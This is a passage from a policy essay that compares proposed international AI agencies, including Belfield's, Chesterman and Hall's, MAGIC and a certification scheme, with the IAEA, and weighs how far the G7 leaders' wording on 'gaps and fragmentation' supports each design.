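Several designs have a very broad remit. Belfield's agency would promote AI as well as police it, and Chesterman and Hall's would also help governments build capacity and share the gains more fairly. An agency with that many jobs might neglect supervision, the job most likely to annoy powerful members. The usual reply is that benefits give poorer states a reason to join, as help with civilian nuclear technology gave them a reason to join the IAEA. Belfield would also keep the policing narrow by controlling only the most advanced AI chips,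 fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

The hardest objection to answer is that a new body would take too long to set up. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and had no model agreement for its wider inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield accepts that his proposed institutions may take years or decades. Trager and colleagues thought in 2023 that states could agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit, but several summits have passed without any attempt to do so. A fair reply is that some parts of these proposals would be useful on their own. A chip registry, for example, would help governments notice large training runs even if they never founded the agency it was meant to serve.

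### From the G7's words to an agency

Someone who cites the G7 leaders' phrase "potential gaps and fragmentation" in support of one of these agencies has to establish five things:

1. Technology governance may have gaps.
2. The supervision of frontier developers is one of them.
3. Existing bodies cannot fill it in time.
4. A new body could.
5. That body should have the proposed design.

The G7 leaders supplied only the first claim. Good evidence for the second comes from other sources, such as the UN Panel's finding that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The third is doubtful for models on sale in Europe, and the fourth depends mostly on the United States and China. The fifth would remain unsettled even if the others were true, because the proposed designs range from a home for testing institutes to a worldwide ban.

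Gaps and fragmentation, the two problems the G7 leaders named, also call for different designs. The inspectorate that OpenAI's founders wanted and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would both fill a gap, since no international body now has a general right to examine a frontier model during development. Neither proposal mainly addresses fragmentation, since either could add another institution and leave the existing codes and declarations as they are.

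Certification is mainly a response to fragmentation. Countries could keep different laws as long as each met the same minimum standard, which is close to the interoperability that the G7 leaders wanted for AI. Their text supports this design more than the others, although they said nothing about refusing imports from countries that fall short. Chesterman and Hall list fragmentation among the four problems their agency should address, and its common testing standards would help. Belfield's agency would reduce fragmentation by harmonising national rules, and his chip registry would fill some of the gaps in what governments know.

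Paragraph 38 does not support MAGIC. MAGIC is meant to address the danger of having many developers, whereas the G7 leaders were concerned about how well governments' rules covered new technology and fitted together. The leaders also credited technological change with strengthening societies and economies, so their statement is weak evidence for a ban on the most advanced AI. They did not mention computing thresholds, inspections or pauses, which other designs rely on.

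When the G7's digital ministers wanted a new mechanism for data flows, they recognised potential gaps and separately said that a mechanism was needed. On AI, the G7's leaders only raised the possibility of gaps.
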